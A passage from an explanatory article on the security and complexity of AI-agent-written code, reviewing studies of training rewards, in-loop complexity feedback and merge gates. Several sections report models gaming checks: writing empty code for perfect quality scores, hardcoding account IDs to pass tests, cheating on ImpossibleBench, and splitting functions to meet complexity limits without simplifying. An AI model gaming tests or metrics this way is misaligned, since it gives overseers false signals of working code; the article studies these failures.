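Defenders of private software also have the advantage of holding the source code, while an attacker may have to work from the finished program or probe it from outside. Open-source projects lack this advantage, and their fixes can reveal flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Projects often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but he thinks secrecy now gives them less time, so they need to release fixes faster.

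Searching first should help defenders most with new code, which includes most of what agents write. Attackers have had decades to study the Linux kernel, but a team can scan a new feature before anyone outside has seen it. Deng, Fan and Meng used AI auditors to check live applications and found vulnerabilities in most of them, which suggests that many teams aren't using this advantage.

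## Ways to keep agent-written code simple

Scanning catches only some of the flaws in new code, so it also helps to have less code to scan. Developers can try to keep agents' code simple by training models differently, giving agents feedback as they work, or checking each change before merging it. The evidence for feedback is the most detailed. When researchers told agents which of their functions were too complex, the agents almost eliminated such functions from small programs, though mostly by splitting them up. The evidence for all three approaches is much stronger for code structure than for security.

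### Rewarding quality in training

Fix A and Fix B earn the same reward if a model is rewarded only for passing tests. Training could also reward quality, but developers often measure quality with a static analyser, and a model can pass an analyser's checks without writing better code.

If the reward for the `can_read` task depended only on low complexity and a clean analyser report, a function that always returned `False` would get the maximum reward. It has a complexity of 1, contains nothing to flag and never gives unauthorised users access, but it would also stop authorised users from opening any document.

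Models sometimes satisfy a quality or security measure by writing no working code. Kadam, who reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, describes several cases. REAL, a training method based on program analysis, found that a model rewarded only for quality wrote empty code or comments. PurpCode, which trains models to write secure code, found that an all-or-nothing security reward taught models to write no code at all. This can also happen outside training. When Islam and colleagues fed quality scores back to models, some deleted the code, and the empty result had a perfect Maintainability Index.

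The methods that avoid this problem combine the quality score with a test of correctness. But a model can also game the tests. Suppose the owner and the listed reader in the four checks for `can_read` have the account numbers 1 and 2:

```python
def can_read(user, doc):
    return user.id in (1, 2)
```

This passes all four checks with a complexity of 1. With the earlier penalty of 0.02 per unit of complexity, it would score 0.98, compared with 0.94 for Fix A. It would fail a fifth check that used a different account. Such cheating is a real risk. Kadam cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set of the benchmark.

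Kadam also trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models with a reward that required code to pass its tests and draw no analyser warnings. Before training, the 31-billion-parameter model produced 26.5 maintainability warnings per thousand lines when it wrote one answer to each task, and 19.2 when it wrote four and kept the best. After training, it produced 12.9, also keeping the best of four. Average cognitive complexity per function was 9.8, 8.9 and 8.4 in the same three conditions. Training therefore reduced the warnings, but its effect on complexity, apart from that of the extra attempts, was within the margin of error for both models.

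Penalising complexity directly can backfire, as it did when Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a model to repair code. Rewarding small edits worked better in their experiments.

A test based on counterexamples, which are specific cases where the code fails, may be harder to game than an analyser. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, a security signal of this kind. Gains measured with FALCON carried over to held-out evaluations much better than those measured with other automated security signals, and FALCON also reduced over-optimisation of the reward. But it rewards security, so it doesn't directly discourage surplus code.

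### When security training adds complexity

Training for security can encourage surplus code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) used GPT-4o to write about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs for training smaller models. Two static analysers found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs, so the researchers gave GPT-4o the warnings and asked it to revise the code. The table shows what happened when they trained StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the results.

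| Rounds of revision | Training programs with warnings | Trained model's programs with warnings | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Three | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

The first round helped a great deal. The next two removed more warnings from the training data, but the model trained on that data did slightly worse on both measures. The researchers blame overengineering, because repeated requests for security led GPT-4o to write more elaborate code. The differences between one round and three are small enough to be due to chance, but the extra rounds brought no benefit.

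Some of the trained models also overengineered their own code. The researchers inspected the models' mistakes and found extra try-except blocks, like the one in Fix B, and wrapper functions in place of simpler calls.

### Measuring complexity while the agent works

Asking for good code has limited effect. In Kadam's experiments, adding a quality instruction to a single request increased maintainability warnings for all four models tested and barely changed complexity. The prompts Orlanski and colleagues tried on SlopCodeBench reduced erosion from the start, but it usually kept rising about as fast as without them.

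In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados and colleagues gave agents feedback as they worked. After each turn in which an agent changes code, the harness measures the cyclomatic complexity of the functions it changed. The harness then adds a message to the agent's context that lists every function above 6, most complex first, with a request to bring each down to 6 or below. One message listed the function `attrib` with a complexity of 18. The list would include Fix B, which has a complexity of 9, but not Fix A, which has a complexity of 3.

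Each message also contains general advice, such as to simplify nested code and move separate jobs into clearly named helper functions. It also has instructions to put correctness first, keep required behaviour and avoid arbitrary one-line wrappers. This advice might change the code even without measurements, so the researchers compared five versions of the experiment.

| Version | Message after each change |
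|---|---|
| No feedback | None |
| Reminder | General advice |
| Complexity | General advice and a list of functions above 6 |
| Coverage | General advice and a list of functions with changed lines that the agent's own tests don't run |
| Combined | General advice and both lists |

The difference between the complexity and reminder versions shows what the complexity list added. But the reminder never mentioned the limit of 6, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents needed the measurements themselves or only needed to know the limit.

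The researchers ran two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two proprietary ones (GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5). In Commit0, the agents rebuilt 25 Python libraries from their specifications. In SlopCodeBench, they extended their own programs on 35 problems. In SWE-EVO, they carried out 35 updates across six existing projects, each to the project's next release.

### The fall in erosion

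The effect was largest on SlopCodeBench.

| Model | Change from the reminder alone | Erosion with the reminder | Further change from complexity feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 |

With complexity feedback, all four models ended with erosion near zero. Average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so it didn't build up as the programs grew. For Haiku, the bare reminder accounted for about nine-tenths of the total reduction. The other models needed the complexity list, or at least a stated limit, to get most of the reduction.

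After receiving the messages, the agents went back to 87% to 94% of the functions on the list, and 94% to 97% met the limit by the end. With only the reminder, the figure was 4% to 18% for functions that had been over the limit.

On Commit0, complexity feedback lowered erosion by 0.07 to 0.27 compared with the reminder, again for all four models. On SWE-EVO, the average reduction was only about 0.004, from a starting level of 0.33, and it was statistically significant for only two models. Most of the code in the SWE-EVO projects was there before the agent started, and the feedback covered only functions that the agent changed, so this kind of feedback can keep new code tidy but won't clean up an old project.

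Coverage feedback did not make code simpler, and on SlopCodeBench it raised erosion by an average of 0.057 compared with the reminder. It could also be slow, because the harness had to rerun the agent's tests after each change. For the two models the researchers timed, these reruns typically took a third or more of the time spent running the model on SlopCodeBench.

### A possible cost in correctness

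Chapados and colleagues found no detectable effect on correctness for any single model, but their estimates were imprecise. On SlopCodeBench, the share of hidden tests that Haiku's programs passed was 5.8 percentage points lower with combined feedback than with the reminder, with a 95% range from 15.9 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

Combined feedback lowered the pass rate there by an average of 1.7 points across the four models, with changes ranging from −3.6 to +0.1 points. In a second statistical analysis of all four models together, the odds of passing a test with combined feedback were 0.82 times the odds with the reminder, a statistically significant drop. A test with a 75% chance of passing with the reminder would have about a 71% chance with combined feedback.

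Any such loss may not come from the complexity list. The average change on SlopCodeBench with complexity feedback alone was +0.3 points (range −1.2 to +1.8). The average effect of combined feedback on Commit0 was +3.1 points, but this was not statistically significant either.

### Splitting functions or simplifying them

An agent can meet a complexity limit without removing a single branch. For example, it could move part of Fix B into a helper function:

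```python
def _check(user, doc):
    try:
        if is_suspended(user):
            return False
        return user.id == doc.owner or user.id in doc.readers
    except Exception:
        return True
```

The helper has a complexity of 4 and the rest of `can_read` has a complexity of 6, so both meet the limit. The program still has the same eight decision points, and it still lets strangers in when the accounts database fails.

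This is why Chapados and colleagues inlined single-use functions, moving their code into the functions that call them, in both the programs written with complexity feedback and those written with the reminder. The table compares the two.

| Model | SlopCodeBench: reduction left after inlining | Branches | Lines | Commit0: reduction left after inlining | Branches | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
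| GPT-6 Luna | 9% | −14% | −4% | 28% | −16% | −4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14% | −16% | −3% | 23% | 0% | +4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10% | −16% | −7% | 17% | +1% | +3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | −4% | −7% | 17% | +4% | +6% |

For GPT-6 Luna on SlopCodeBench, the reduction of 0.692 shrank to 0.063. Haiku kept more of its reduction there, but it had little erosion left to remove. The SlopCodeBench programs lost some branches, so the agents weren't only moving code around. On Commit0, the number of branches hardly changed for DeepSeek and GLM, and rose slightly for Haiku.

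Inlining also undoes useful splits, so this check understates the benefit for readers. The researchers looked at the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs, and in 17 of them the agent had divided the code into clearly named parts that could be tested separately. A maintainer might well prefer those parts to one long function.

The benefit for security is much less certain. Chapados and colleagues didn't count vulnerabilities. If the number of flaws depends mostly on the amount of code, 3% to 7% fewer lines on SlopCodeBench would mean only slightly fewer flaws, and on Commit0 three models' programs got longer.

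### Checks before merging

A team can also refuse to merge code that breaks a rule, such as a limit on complexity. The results from *Metrics-in-the-Loop* suggest that agents would usually comply, often by splitting functions. A limit of 6 would catch Fix B, which McCabe's limit of 10 allows, but neither limit would catch the original `can_read`.

**Static analysis gates** reject code that draws warnings. Kadam tested a loop in which three analysis tools check the code and the model revises it. The loop keeps a revision only if it passes the visible tests and has fewer warnings. The table compares this with other methods on Gemma 4 31B. In "best of four", the model writes four answers. A program discards those that fail the visible tests, then picks the one with the fewest warnings, weighted by seriousness. In the reviewer method, a second instance of the model criticises the code before the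 first revises it.

| Method | Maintainability warnings per thousand lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Programs with security warnings | Programs that worked and withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 | 9.8 | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Reviewer | 23.1 | 8.8 | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 35.6% | 40.1% |
| Analysis loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 15.4% | 38.4% |

The loop removed about 60% of the maintainability warnings and cut the share of programs with security warnings by two-thirds. But its code was no simpler than the best of four answers and did no better against real attacks. A language model also judged the best-of-four code more readable for all four models in the experiment.

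Kadam also cites results that show why a clean report from an analyser is not enough. In a test of CORE, a tool that revises code until an analyser accepts it, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions the analyser had accepted. In another experiment, attacks succeeded against 14.5% of programs in which two security analysers had found no problems.

A gate can also miss an agent's removal of a security check. In the experiment by Chen, Bian and colleagues, a static analysis gate raised the share of sequences with more hidden security problems from 12.5% to 20.8%, because deleting one of these checks triggers no warning. Combining the gate with tests undid that increase.

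**Limits on change size** have less direct support. Kadam cites evidence that rejected agent pull requests tend to be larger, but that may be because large changes are harder to get right. Chen, Bian and colleagues found that changing far fewer lines didn't by itself reduce hidden security problems.

An agent can meet a limit on the size of each change by splitting its work into several changes. That makes each one easier to review but doesn't reduce the total amount of code. A limit that counts deleted lines as well as added ones could discourage simplification, since deleting an obsolete 500-line file would count as a 500-line change. Limiting only added lines would avoid this.

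In a **simplification pass**, an agent tidies code that already works. One pass may be better than many, since only the first round of refactoring clearly helped in the experiment by Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues. Kadam's reviewer method is similar, though the reviewer looks at more than simplicity. On the four models, the method lowered average cognitive complexity by 6% to 13% compared with a single answer.

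A simplification pass can also remove code that the program needs, like the input check that a model deleted in the experiment by Chen, Bian and colleagues. A team would need to protect such checks explicitly or test for them.

### Whether simpler code was safer

Kadam's comparison measured both complexity and resistance to attack. On Gemma 4 31B, the reviewer and best-of-four methods produced almost equally complex code, but only best of four clearly raised the share of programs that worked and withstood attacks. It chose answers based partly on their security warnings, which probably helped more than the small fall in complexity.

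This is only indirect evidence. Kadam measured complexity and attacks on different sets of tasks, and a program had to work correctly to count as secure, so some of the gain may have come from fewer ordinary bugs. The programs were also too small to show what happens when complexity builds up over months.

Only 70 of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed measured any aspect of quality besides the one they were trying to improve, so few could have answered the question. Studies of security training, for example, usually didn't measure readability.

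The tests on agents therefore show that these remedies change the structure of code, but not that they make it more secure by simplifying it. The debloating experiments did count vulnerabilities before and after removing code, but they removed unused features from human-written applications.
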